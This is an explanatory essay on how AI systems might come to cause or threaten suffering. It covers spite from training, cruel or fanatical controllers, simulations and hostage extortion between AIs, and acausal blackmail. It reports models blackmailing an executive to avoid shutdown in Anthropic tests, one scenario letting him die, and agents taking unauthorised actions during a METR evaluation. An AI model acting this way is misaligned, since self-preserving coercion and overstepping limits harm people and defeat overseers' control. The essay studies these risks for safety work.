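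Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, suggests that if models take their character from what people have written about beings like them, the problem could get much worse once they see themselves as superhuman AIs, because the writing about those is far darker. This is a conjecture, and developers can add kinder material to the training data. Still, it is a reason a superintelligence might be less likely than today's models to inherit a helpful assistant's character.

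The motives behind real misconduct by AI agents have so far looked much less villainous. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated unauthorised actions that a large group of agents took during an evaluation in July 2026. In August, it judged that the agents seemed to have acted mainly to find out how the evaluation was scoring them.

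## How could an AI come to want suffering, or serve someone who does?

A language model that makes cruel statements may only be playing a role. To torture people for years on its own initiative, an AI would need a lasting preference for harming them. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the most developed account of how training might produce such a preference. It defines *spite* as a final preference for frustrating what others want, at least under some conditions.

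### What counts as spite

One simple way to write down a spiteful agent's goal is as a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them:

*U* = *x* − *ky*.

Here *x* is the agent's own gain, *y* is the other party's gain, and *k* is a number above zero. The larger *k* is, the more the agent will give up to hurt the other party. If *k* is 0.5, it would pay up to 50 cents to make the other party lose a dollar. An agent with *k* = 0 is indifferent to the other party, and one with a negative *k* wants the other party to gain.

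Suppose two AIs have to agree on how to split 100 units of energy, and both get nothing if they fail. One offers the other 30 and proposes to keep 70. A self-interested AI accepts, because 30 is more than nothing. A spiteful AI with *k* = 0.5 scores the offer at 30 − 0.5 × 70 = −5, so it prefers no deal. It will accept a share *s* only if

*s* − *k*(100 − *s*) ≥ 0, which means *s* ≥ 100*k*/(1 + *k*).

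That comes to about 33 units when *k* is 0.5, and 50 when *k* is 1.

Spite also makes fighting more attractive. Suppose a war would destroy 20 units of the AI's own energy and 50 of its rival's. A self-interested AI would lose 20, but a spiteful AI that counts its rival's loss as a gain of 25 would come out 5 ahead by its own values. Macé and colleagues are concerned about this kind of destructive conflict, and also that a spiteful AI might harm people simply because it values harming them.

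A spiteful AI need not cause pain, since it could frustrate people by ruining their projects. But under the formula, it would prefer torture to killing if a life can be worse than no life at all. If a dead person's *y* is 0, a person in agony has a *y* of −100, and *k* = 0.5, the agony is worth 50 to the AI. The resources needed to keep the victim alive would reduce that value, but only very slightly for a superintelligence.

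Other motives can look like spite from outside. A firm competing for a contract hurts its rival by winning, but unlike a spiteful firm, it wouldn't mind if the rival found an equally good contract elsewhere. Someone who punishes a thief only to deter theft has no reason to continue once they are certain nobody will ever hear of the punishment, but a vengeful person does. In a game like chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, so *y* = −*x* and *U* = (1 + *k*)*x*, which is highest when *x* is highest. Spiteful and self-interested players would therefore choose the same moves, and we couldn't tell them apart by watching them play.

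The formula describes an agent that is spiteful towards everyone, which Macé and colleagues say is rare in humans. Vengefulness is far more common. In a vengeful agent, *k* is above zero only for those it thinks have wronged it or broken some rule. An agent can also be spiteful only towards members of a particular group.

### How training could favour spite

Macé and colleagues describe four ways that training could select for spite, and the most direct is competition for rank. Suppose developers train two AIs in the same simulated world and keep whichever scores higher. If both would normally score 50, but one gives up 5 points to destroy 20 of the other's, it wins by 45 to 30 and the developers keep it. An AI that likes hurting its rivals will do well under this rule. The effect should be weaker when many AIs compete, because an AI that gives up 5 points to hurt one rival out of a hundred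 falls behind all the others.

An AI might also copy spite from people. If it learns by imitating humans who retaliate even when they gain nothing, it might come to want retaliation for its own sake, because that desire fits the examples well. It could also learn spite from human mistakes. Negotiators often overestimate how much one side must lose for the other to gain, and an AI that learned from them might come to treat the other side's gains as bad in themselves.

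Spite could also come from a lesson that generalises badly. Macé and colleagues give the example of a *grim trigger*, a policy of cooperating until the other party cheats once and then punishing them forever. If every AI in training follows this policy, none of them has a reason to cheat, so the punishment never happens and training never makes it less harsh. The harshness would go unnoticed until somebody broke a rule after training. A network may also learn a simple desire to hurt cheaters more easily than it learns to calculate how much punishment is useful.

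Finally, a reputation for spite can benefit an agent, because others may give in to its demands if they believe it will accept heavy losses in a fight. Economists have studied this with models in which agents pursue whatever they happen to prefer, but selection keeps the preferences that earn the most money. Training is similar in that it rewards an AI for its results, whatever its motives.

For example, in a textbook market, two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units they make. Firm A may be self-interested or spiteful with *k* = 1. If it is spiteful, it cares only about how far its profit exceeds Firm B's.

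| Situation | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms are self-interested | 16 | 16 |
| A is spiteful and B knows it | 18 | 9 |
| A is spiteful and B doesn't know it | 12 | 8 |
| Both firms are spiteful | 0 | 0 |

Two self-interested firms make 4 units each and sell them at a price of 4. If firm A is spiteful, it makes 6 units whatever firm B does, because that maximises the gap between their profits. If B knows this, its best response is to cut back to 3 units, and A earns more than it would have by pursuing profit. If B doesn't know, it makes 4 units as usual, the price falls to 2, and A earns less than it would have by pursuing profit. If both firms are spiteful, they make 6 units each and the price falls to zero.

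So spite raises a firm's profit here only if others can see it and don't share it. Macé and colleagues note that economists have found that selection doesn't favour preferences about others' welfare when nobody can observe those preferences. Spite this strong couldn't take over completely, because a self-interested firm facing a spiteful one still earns 9, while a second spiteful firm would earn nothing. The result also depends on the type of game. Macé and colleagues point to *strategic substitution*, where more effort by one side makes extra effort less worthwhile for the other, as in this market or in a game of Chicken.

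W. D. Hamilton derived a separate rule for when spite can spread even if no animal recognises it. Suppose a spiteful animal harms itself by *c* in order to harm whichever animal it meets by *b*. If animals meet at random, the harm falls equally on spiteful and ordinary animals, and the spiteful ones do worse by *c*. If instead a fraction *r* of encounters always pair a spiteful animal with an ordinary one, and the rest are random, the spiteful animals do better on average by *rb* − *c*, so spite spreads if *r* is greater than *c*/*b*. An AI that trains mainly against copies of itself mostly meets its own kind, so this mechanism should work against spite.

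These arguments are all about what selection would favour in simple games. Macé and colleagues report no experiment in which training produced a spiteful AI, and they say they would be less worried if networks trained on many such games learned no motives about other agents' preferences.

### Would a less spiteful AI be easier to exploit?

Most of the remedies Macé and colleagues propose remove the reward for spite. Developers could select AIs by their own scores and ignore whether they beat their rivals. They could replace games with a winner and a loser with tasks that teach the same skills, reward agents for benefiting one another, and filter pointless retaliation out of the training data. They could also search for situations that provoke an AI into conflict and penalise any spite they find. That would require a test for spite, and nobody has a good one. An AI should sometimes punish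 others for cheating, so punishment alone doesn't show spite.

These measures are meant to help even if the AI is misaligned. An agent tends to protect its preferences, so an AI that isn't spiteful might stay that way, just as a spiteful one would. But this works only if the motives an AI picks up during training predictably affect its final goals, and Macé and colleagues are not confident that this is so. They still consider the work worthwhile, partly because some of the measures would take little effort.

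They also worry that the measures could backfire. In the energy example, an AI with *k* = 0.5 will reject any offer below about 33 units, while an AI with no spite will accept 1. A rival that knows this will offer the AI with no spite only 1 unit. If that AI is working for humanity, humanity also gets the worse deal.

Macé and colleagues answer that removing an AI's spite makes it easier to exploit only if its rivals find out and change their behaviour. The rivals may know little about how developers trained it, or may have settled on their demands beforehand. The example of the two firms supports this point, since hidden spite gave firm A no bargaining power to lose. And if reducing spite matters mostly when alignment has failed, the AI that gets the bad deal will usually be a misaligned one, which people have less reason to protect. Macé and colleagues therefore think that reducing spite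 is only "moderately more likely" to do good than harm. Their answer is weakest for an aligned AI whose rivals can inspect its code.

### People who think wrongdoers should suffer

An AI could acquire a retributive goal even if nothing went wrong in training. Many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide notes that the suffering they have in mind is often more than deterrence or rehabilitation would require. An AI that faithfully copied human values could inherit this belief.

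For many people, retribution seems to be a final goal. According to a review of research on revenge that Macé and colleagues cite, people deciding on a punishment focus more on whether it fits the offence than on whether it will prevent another. In economic games, they take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. When asked to justify their revenge, people say they want to deter others, but the review suggests they often think of this reason afterwards.

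A small but non-negligible share of people may want others punished forever. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 met the conditions for inclusion. One question was whether, if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. The essay counts only respondents who agreed, answered "forever" when asked how long the worst people should feel unbearable pain, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved this. They made up 11–14% of the samples in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Religion can't be the whole explanation, because most of the British and Chinese respondents were atheists or agnostics.

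These figures are probably too high. The respondents were paid online volunteers who didn't represent their countries, many of them gave inconsistent answers, and agreeing with an abstract statement takes little effort. The essay acknowledges these problems. But even if the true figure were only 1%, that would be about 80 million people worldwide.

Whether an AI would act on such wishes depends on how it combined different people's values. In these figures, at least three-quarters of respondents in every country did not consistently want a hell, so an AI that did only what most people could accept would not build one. But it might have to build millions of hells if it gave everyone a share of the universe to use as they pleased.

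An AI that followed Yudkowsky's CEV would instead act on what people would want if they were better informed. This should help where cruelty rests on a factual mistake, such as a belief that some minority is plotting to destroy everyone else. According to the essay, it probably wouldn't help with the most committed believers, who may want above all to be more devout and may regard changing their minds as a sin. In the essay's example, a religious dictator gains control of a superintelligence in 2040 after a lifetime of ordering torture and executions. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI devoted to his wishes might spare him this by changing the world to match his beliefs.

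The essay suggests, very speculatively, that an AI eager to please such a person might build a hell without being asked, to make his scriptures come true. It also says that no serious theologian is known to have proposed building one, and that most believers would consider it blasphemy.

### Obeying a cruel person

An AI with no cruel goals of its own could still torture people if its owner ordered it to. Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that the people most likely to give such orders are also unusually likely to seek power. They use "malevolent" for people who score very high on at least some of the four *Dark Tetrad* personality traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism.

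People who have one of these traits tend to have the others. Sadism alone would not get anyone into power, but Machiavellianism and narcissism often come with an obsession with power or fame and may help a sadist win it. Some studies suggest that people with such traits are over-represented among business, military and political leaders. Stalin, for example, gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Hitler had the men who tried to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and repeatedly watched a film of the hangings.

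Althaus and Baumann call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to long-term risks fairly weak. Historians may notice sadism in rulers who killed millions and overlook it in rulers who did not. Power may make people crueller, and the conditions that produce dictatorships also favour whoever is most willing to murder rivals. Many studies of psychopaths use prisoners, who are probably a poor guide to those clever enough to avoid prison. Malevolent people can also be hard to recognise. Churchill, for example, said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin.

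The argument requires only a real chance that one sadistic leader gains control of a superintelligence, even if most leaders aren't sadists. Past tyrants all eventually died, and while they ruled they depended on guards and officials who could desert them. Althaus and Baumann ask the reader to imagine Hitler or Stalin with an obedient superintelligence and a way to copy his mind into a computer. He could rule indefinitely, and nobody would be left to restrain him.

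Making AIs more obedient would increase the risk that one tortures people because its owner wants it to. In the invented figures used earlier, an AI with such an owner complied half the time, so perfect obedience would double the risk from this route, from 5 × 10^-5 to 10^-4. It would also eliminate AIs with goals that nobody controls, but those matter far more to the risk of extinction than to the risk of torture. Someone who wants to prevent both therefore has good reason to work on controlling AIs and to care who ends up controlling them.

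### Fanatics

Cruel orders can also come from people who are not sadists. *What is malevolence*, another forum essay, points out that people with dark traits can also have moral convictions. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* suggests that a fanatic who thinks it morally good to make wrongdoers suffer may be more worrying than a sadist. A fanatic may count everyone who rejects their ideology, and therefore most of humanity, as a wrongdoer.

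*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. By its count, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and fanatical actors were responsible for about 69% of all deaths from mass violence in that period. It calls many of its classifications debatable. Deaths are also an imperfect measure of cruelty, since a regime can kill millions without wanting them to suffer, or torture people without killing them.

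A commenter on the essay objected that mainstream ideologies can be just as dangerous, citing the killing of between 500,000 and one million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence. This is a fair warning against looking for dangerous people only among one's enemies. It applies less clearly to endless torture, which requires someone to value the suffering itself.

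The essay estimates that between 500 million and a billion people hold fanatical views, though the number depends heavily on the definition. It identifies only three governments as clearly fanatical, those of Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together these countries have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output, and the essay thinks they have almost no chance of catching up with the leading AI companies. But fanatics could steal a finished AI or seize power in a country that already had one. The essay therefore recommends better security at AI companies, controls on the computing power needed for advanced AI, and measures to prevent AI-assisted coups.

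Another safeguard is an AI that refuses to torture people no matter who gives the order. Some developers already train models on written principles, which could include one against torture. This would protect people from a cruel user, but a cruel developer could leave that principle out. An AI that will disobey its owner is also harder to correct if its principles contain errors. A narrow rule against torture carries less of this risk than a full set of human values would, because it gives the AI a reason to refuse an order without giving it a broader goal to pursue.

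## When would causing or threatening suffering be useful to an AI that does not value it?

Suppose an AI wants only to make paperclips, gives human suffering no weight and has no cruel owner. It could still hurt people if that got it more paperclips than any other use of the same resources. The simplest case is torturing someone for a password, but a superintelligence would usually have better methods, such as guessing the password, stealing it or persuading someone to reveal it. People in pain also give false answers. The more serious possibilities are threats and experiments on minds that can suffer.

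### Simulations run for information

Bostrom describes a "mind crime" in which an AI simulates people in enough detail that the simulations are conscious. The AI would do this to learn about human psychology, and some of the situations it tested might be horrible.

Sotala and Gloor add that an AI might simulate the history of life on Earth to locate the "Great Filter", a hypothetical obstacle that would explain why we see no other civilisations. If the obstacle usually comes before intelligence evolves, the AI can expect few other civilisations in space. A faithful simulation would include the hunger, disease and predation that occurred in evolution. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide suggests that whoever ran it might leave the suffering in, either to keep the results accurate or to save effort.

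Anaesthetising the simulated animals would spoil this experiment, because animals that feel no pain behave differently. So an indifferent AI can have a reason to leave suffering in a simulation, but it has no general reason to add more. A simulation of ordinary life would contain roughly as much pain as ordinary life does. The AI would need to simulate torture only if it wanted to know how minds behave under torture.

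The AI would also need a particular reason to simulate anyone now alive. Before a takeover, it might want to predict what a certain general or the head of a rival company would do. Afterwards, simulating generic humans would probably serve most purposes just as well.

Simulations use computing power that the AI could put towards its final goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the *n*th run of an experiment gives the AI information worth 100/*n*, because later runs mostly confirm what earlier ones showed. If each run uses computing power worth 1, the AI stops after about 100 runs. Bostrom likewise expects an AI to discard its simulations once it has nothing more to learn from them. The AI also may not need simulations detailed enough to be conscious. Weather forecasters don't track every molecule of air, and a crude model of a person that gives the right answer takes less computing power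 than a conscious one. Nobody knows how much a superintelligence could work out about people from the records it would already have.

In a 2016 essay, Gloor described an exception for AIs whose goals are easy to meet, such as a "paperclip protector" that cares only about keeping one paperclip safe, or an AI that cares only about its own reward signal. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible gives up some paperclips for every computer it builds, but the protector has hardly any other use for the rest of the galaxy. If the protector therefore gave up only 0.001 per run instead of 1, it would stop after about 100,000 runs instead of 100.

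Bostrom argues that a reasonable AI never becomes completely certain that it has succeeded, so it always has something to gain by checking again. Even after locking its paperclip away, the protector could spend millions of years simulating civilisations that might one day try to steal it. Modest goals therefore make an AI safer only if it is content with a good chance of meeting them.

### Suffering workers

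An AI might also build pain into its workers to guide their behaviour. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as running from danger, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build up skills and friendships over time. An AI that wanted its workers to do fixed jobs might therefore find fear useful but not joy. But the philosopher David Pearce has argued that different degrees of pleasure could guide a mind without any suffering. If both designs worked, an indifferent AI would pick whichever used fewer resources.

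Even an AI that cared about suffering might accept some to avoid delay. Bostrom has estimated that every second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. An AI that wanted to maximise total happiness and took this estimate literally would count a day spent finding a painless design for its workers as a loss of about 9 × 10^18 potential lives. Sotala and Gloor think such an AI might go ahead with a painful design instead.

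The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) argues that an AI indifferent to suffering would create minds that suffer if doing so helped its goals even slightly. It cites evolution as a precedent, since evolution produced vast numbers of animals in pain without aiming at pain. But a superintelligence could redesign its workers from scratch, which evolution couldn't do with animals. The essay concedes that such processes might also create happy minds by accident.

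### Could a simulation suffer?

A simulated person can suffer only if consciousness depends on what a system computes and not on living tissue, and theories of consciousness disagree about this. The simulation would also have to carry out the relevant computation itself, because an AI might predict a scream without anything in the computer being in pain. Finally, the computation would have to include whatever makes pain unpleasant.

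Sotala and Gloor point out that the simpler a program can be and still suffer, the more suffering programs an indifferent AI is likely to run. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed, most worker programs may be incapable of it. Detailed simulations of humans might still suffer, because a faithful copy could include whatever makes humans able to suffer.

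### When a threat pays

The threats discussed here pass between parties who can communicate, unlike the acausal threats in the next section.

Suppose a threatener demands something worth *G* to it. The target gives in with probability *q*. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, which costs it *C*. On average the threatener gains

*qG* − (1 − *q*)*C*.

The threat is worth making if *qG* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, or equivalently if *q* is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*). If *G* is 100 and *C* is 10, the break-even point is 10/110, or about 9%. On average, the threatener gains 20 − 8 = 12 when *q* is 20% and loses 4.5 when *q* is 5%.

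The target compares what it would lose by giving in, *L*, with the harm it expects if it refuses. If the threatened harm is *H* and the target thinks the threatener would carry out the threat with probability *b*, the expected harm is *bH*, so the target does better to give in if *bH* is greater than *L*. For example, if *L* is 100 and *b* is 20%, giving in is better only if *H* is greater than 500.

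This explains why an AI that doesn't value pain might still threaten torture. *H* matters to the target, but the threatener bears only *C*, so among harms with the same *C*, it will prefer to threaten the one the target most wants to avoid. Extreme threats can backfire, though, because the target may find them harder to believe, which lowers *b*.

The calculation assumes the threatener is committed, meaning it has bound itself in advance to carry out the threat. Without a commitment, it would save its 10 after a refusal by not carrying out the threat. A target that foresees this sets *b* at zero and refuses.

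A threatener can solve this problem by building a machine that carries out the threat automatically, by adopting keeping its word as a final goal, as Bostrom suggested, or by relying on its reputation. Suppose nobody will believe an AI until it has punished one refusal, after which *q* rises to 20% for every later threat. The AI loses 10 by carrying out the first punishment and gains 12 on average from each later threat, so on average it comes out ahead after one more threat. An AI that had defeated everybody would have no use for such a reputation, because there would be nobody left to threaten.

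Commitment doesn't help against a target that never gives in. If *q* is zero, a committed threatener loses 10. A threatener that knows this beforehand is better off not making the threat. A later section covers whether an agent can become such a target and convince others that it has.

If both sides knew everything about each other, nobody would need to be hurt, because the threatener would make only threats that were going to work. Torture would happen when somebody miscalculated, for example if the threatener expected the target to give in but the target thought it was bluffing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide says that AIs would have an incentive to avoid this outcome because it leaves all of them worse off. But it also says that the usual causes of war between rational opponents are likely to apply to AIs. It cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that states go to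 war partly because they have reasons to exaggerate their strength and partly because they can't always bind themselves to keep a bargain. Superintelligence might reduce both problems but wouldn't necessarily remove them.

### Threatening people directly

*G* should count only what the threatener gains over its next-best plan. Suppose a superintelligence wants a factory worth 100 and could seize it at a cost of 1. A threat can save it at most that 1, so *G* is 1. If *C* is still 10, threatening the owner is better than seizing the factory only if the owner gives in more than 10/11 of the time, or about 91%.

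A superintelligence that can take whatever it wants therefore gains little by threatening humans. It might still want information that only one person knows, but it could try persuasion, payment or deception first. Once it needs nothing more from people, *G* is zero.

A weaker AI might gain more from causing or threatening suffering, because while people can still switch it off, their cooperation is valuable and it can't get that by force. But it would struggle to imprison people and torture them for years, because other people would come to rescue them. It could more easily threaten to reveal a secret or damage a computer system. So an AI strong enough to carry out prolonged torture would usually have little reason to threaten humans with it, unless it was trying to influence another powerful agent that cared about them.

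### People as hostages

Suppose there are two powerful AIs, a guardian that cares about people and an extortionist that doesn't. The extortionist demands territory worth 100 units, a tenth of what the guardian holds, and threatens to torture a million people if the guardian refuses. Keeping a million people alive would take almost none of a superintelligence's resources, say 0.001 units. The break-even value of *q*, the probability that the guardian gives in, is then 0.001/100.001, or about one in 100,000.

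The resources needed to torture people would hardly deter the extortionist, but the losses from a war might. If the guardian would retaliate and make the extortionist lose another 50, the break-even value would rise to about a third.

Sotala and Gloor describe a version of this case in which a superintelligence creates large numbers of suffering minds to extort an opponent that disvalues suffering. They also warn that some safety measures could invite such extortion. For instance, developers might give an AI a simple fallback goal in case its main goal is faulty. If the fallback were to reduce suffering, rival AIs would have an incentive to create suffering to control that AI.

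The hostage case requires at least two powerful agents, so no AI can have taken complete control before its rivals appeared. One of the agents has to care about people and have something that another wants. This target could be a perfectly aligned AI, an AI with only a slight concern for humans, or a human ruler with an obedient AI. If every AI were indifferent to people, none could use them as hostages against another.

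So progress on alignment could make the hostage case more likely, by producing an AI that cares about people while other AIs do not. That AI would also protect people, and might be strong enough to stop an extortionist from taking them hostage. Alignment work does harm here only if the added danger outweighs the added protection, and nobody has estimated either.

The extortionist also has to know what the guardian cares about. In a forum discussion of risks to people now alive, one participant thought such blackmail would become likely with 10 to 100 powerful AIs, but added that AIs would foresee the danger and hide their real preferences. A guardian that did this could not openly defend people, because that would reveal that it cared about them.

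The extortionist then needs hostages. Living people would be the most convincing, but it would have to capture them. Simulated people would be easier to obtain, but another participant in the discussion objected that the extortionist would first have to solve the problem of consciousness and prove to the guardian that the simulations could suffer. Proof may not be necessary. If the guardian thought there was a 10% chance that a billion simulated people were conscious, it might take the threat as seriously as one against 100 million people who were certainly conscious.

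A threat is also useful only if the AI would gain more from it than from a trade. With *G* = 100, *C* = 10 and *q* = 60%, the extortionist gains 60 − 4 = 56 on average. If it could gain 60 by trading with the guardian, it would do better to trade. AIs that can make reliable agreements therefore have less reason to take hostages. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide recommends research on cooperation between AIs partly for this reason.

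These conditions make the hostage case much less likely than the existence of several powerful AIs. But the hostage case doesn't require any AI to value suffering, and it gives a very powerful AI a possible reason to torture people, which a direct threat to humans does not.

### Blackmail experiments on language models

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether language models would make a simpler kind of threat. The model played Alex, an AI that handled email for a fictional company and could send messages. It learned from the emails that the company was about to shut it down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. *Thought Branches* (2025), which adapts the scenario for other research, also describes a private scratchpad where the model could plan.

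Many models used the affair for blackmail. VentureBeat quotes one message that ended, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. Willison, who blogs about language models, describes a chart that gives 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures cover only some of the 16 models Anthropic tested. According to The Decoder, the 96% for Claude comes from a text-only version of the test, and the researchers had tailored the scenarios to Anthropic's models.

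In a more extreme scenario, the models could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert that would have saved his life. Neither scenario involved torture, but the blackmail scenario shows that a model can identify that someone has something to lose and write a clear conditional threat without being told to.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticise this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare it to the 1970s studies of apes that seemed to have learned sign language, in which researchers unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. They point out that, by the experimenters' own account, the blackmail scenario closed off the model's other ways to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure, so we can't tell whether a model would do the same in a less contrived situation. They also compare a model to an actor,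 whose convincing performance as a gangster is little evidence of how the actor behaves offstage. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that such experiments can't measure how often similar behaviour occurs in real use.

These are good reasons not to treat 96% as a forecast. The test is still some evidence of what a model might do when blackmail looks like its only option, which is when a threat is most useful. Blackmail seems to become much less common when models have another option. In a study by Gomez, discussed in Hryszko's *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (2026), the average blackmail rate across ten models fell from about 39% to 1.2% when they had a channel for raising their concerns with an outside authority.

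Other results fit less well with the idea that the models were calculating what a threat would gain them. Some models blackmailed the executive even when their replacement shared their goals. An AI that cared only about its goals would have had little to gain by preventing such a replacement.

Hryszko also ran a simplified version of the scenario 200 times per model under each of three conditions. With neutral background information, Gemini 2.5 Pro used blackmail or another form of coercion 41.5% of the time, Grok-4 5.5%, Claude Opus 4 2% and GPT-4o never. Two of these models had blackmailed the executive at least 95% of the time in Anthropic's test. Hryszko suggests that developers may have added safeguards since then, but his test also required models to answer in a single step, whereas Anthropic's let them act over several. Either way, one model's rate can vary greatly between versions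 of the same scenario.

In another condition, Hryszko told the models that their colleagues had trusted and valued them for 18 months. Gemini's rate fell to 19%, although its goal and the emails stayed the same. Hryszko thinks that training teaches models both to please users and to suspect them, and that models fall back on coercion when pleasing people fails. The experiment doesn't establish this, and a simpler explanation is that a model playing a trusted colleague is less likely to behave like a blackmailer. Trust may also not have caused the whole difference, because the added text told the model that nobody was testing it.

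Anthropic now favours a similar explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think Claude treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story wasn't named Claude. Training a model on new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

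Training the model on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, a smaller drop than the researchers expected. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which people asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and the AI gave thoughtful answers.

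Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in the original test. This is a large improvement, but the test has become less informative. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the ones in the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did. Newer models may also have read about the experiment, since Anthropic published it before their training. Anthropic says its methods can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

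## What is acausal blackmail, and does Roko's basilisk give anyone a reason to comply?

The models in Anthropic's blackmail test had to send an email, because nobody can give in to a threat they don't know about. Some writers think an *acausal* threat could work without a message, perhaps even before the threatener exists, if the target can work out what the threatener would do to them. The idea grew out of a puzzle about money in boxes.

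### Newcomb's problem

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a standard version of the puzzle. A woman faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice and left. If the predictor expected her to take only box B, that box contains the million. Otherwise it is empty.

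Followers of *causal decision theory* choose the act that will cause the best results. They take both boxes, because their choice can't change what is in box B, and taking both gets them an extra $1,000 either way. Followers of *evidential decision theory* choose the act they would most like to learn they had done. They take only box B, because people who do that get an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while people who take both get 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

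The predictor doesn't have to be nearly this good. If its guesses are right with probability *a*, taking only box B is worth *a* × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking only box B is better if *a* is above 50.05%. But if the predictor is flipping a coin, taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

Evidential decision theory does badly in other cases. In one hypothetical case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion in some people's arteries causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking. An evidential decision theorist who enjoys smoking will give it up because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, even though quitting can't remove the lesion.

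Yudkowsky and Soares propose *functional decision theory*, under which an agent treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure and picks the output that would have the best results. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has a model of the woman's decision procedure, so if the procedure had a different output, the prediction would differ too. A functional decision theorist therefore takes only box B. She still smokes in the lesion case, because the lesion contains no model of her. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the woman and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, which both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, although no signal passes between them.

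### Cooperating with a copy

Now suppose you and an exact psychological copy of yourself are in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each of you must cooperate or defect, with these results for you:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A causal decision theorist defects, because that earns an extra $1,000 whatever the copy does. The copy reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. A functional decision theorist sees that the copy will reach the same conclusion, so the only possible results are $1,000,000 each or $1,000 each. Both therefore cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

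Functional decision theory developed from two earlier proposals, Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory* and the cryptographer Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory*. Timeless decision theory handles these cases in much the same way. Under updateless decision theory, an agent picks the best *policy*, a rule fixing in advance what it does in every situation it might meet. It follows that policy even after learning something that makes the policy look bad.

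*The Hour I First Believed* (2018) gives an example. God tosses a coin. If it lands tails, He gives you $1 million, but only if you are the sort of person who would pay Him $5 on heads. It lands heads, and He asks for the $5. Paying can no longer win you anything. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $5 = $499,997.50 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

Philosophers still disagree about these theories. Defenders of causal decision theory say that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards people for what they choose, regardless of how they reason, and that anyone can choose to leave box A behind.

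### Blackmail without a message

Suppose Alice somehow has a complete copy of the code for Bob, an AI that somebody will build in the future. She reads it and sees that Bob will hurt her unless she leaves him a large sum of money. She might pay, although Bob does not exist yet and has never contacted her. This is *acausal blackmail*, a threat that works only through the target's reasoning about what the threatener would do.

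If Bob follows causal decision theory, he has no reason to hurt Alice for not paying. By the time he can act, she has either paid or not, and hurting her won't change that. Alice can see this in his code, so she has nothing to fear. But if Bob follows a theory that lets him cooperate with a copy of himself, he may treat Alice's reading of his code as a prediction that depends on his policy. He may then have a reason to punish her, but only because she can read his code.

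### Roko's post

On 23 July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko applied this kind of reasoning to a future superintelligence. He imagined a benevolent AI that followed CEV, Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what people would want if they were better informed. Such an AI would wish that people had built it sooner, because more than 150,000 people die every day and it could have saved many of them. Roko suggested that it might therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about existential risks but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. Fear of punishment would make people give more. He thought the AI would be especially likely to punish people who had already considered this.

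RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a hostile but detailed account, also describes Roko's proposed way to escape the threat. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of the universe. So if you buy a lottery ticket and firmly intend to donate the winnings, some version of you will win and make an enormous donation, which might satisfy the AI.

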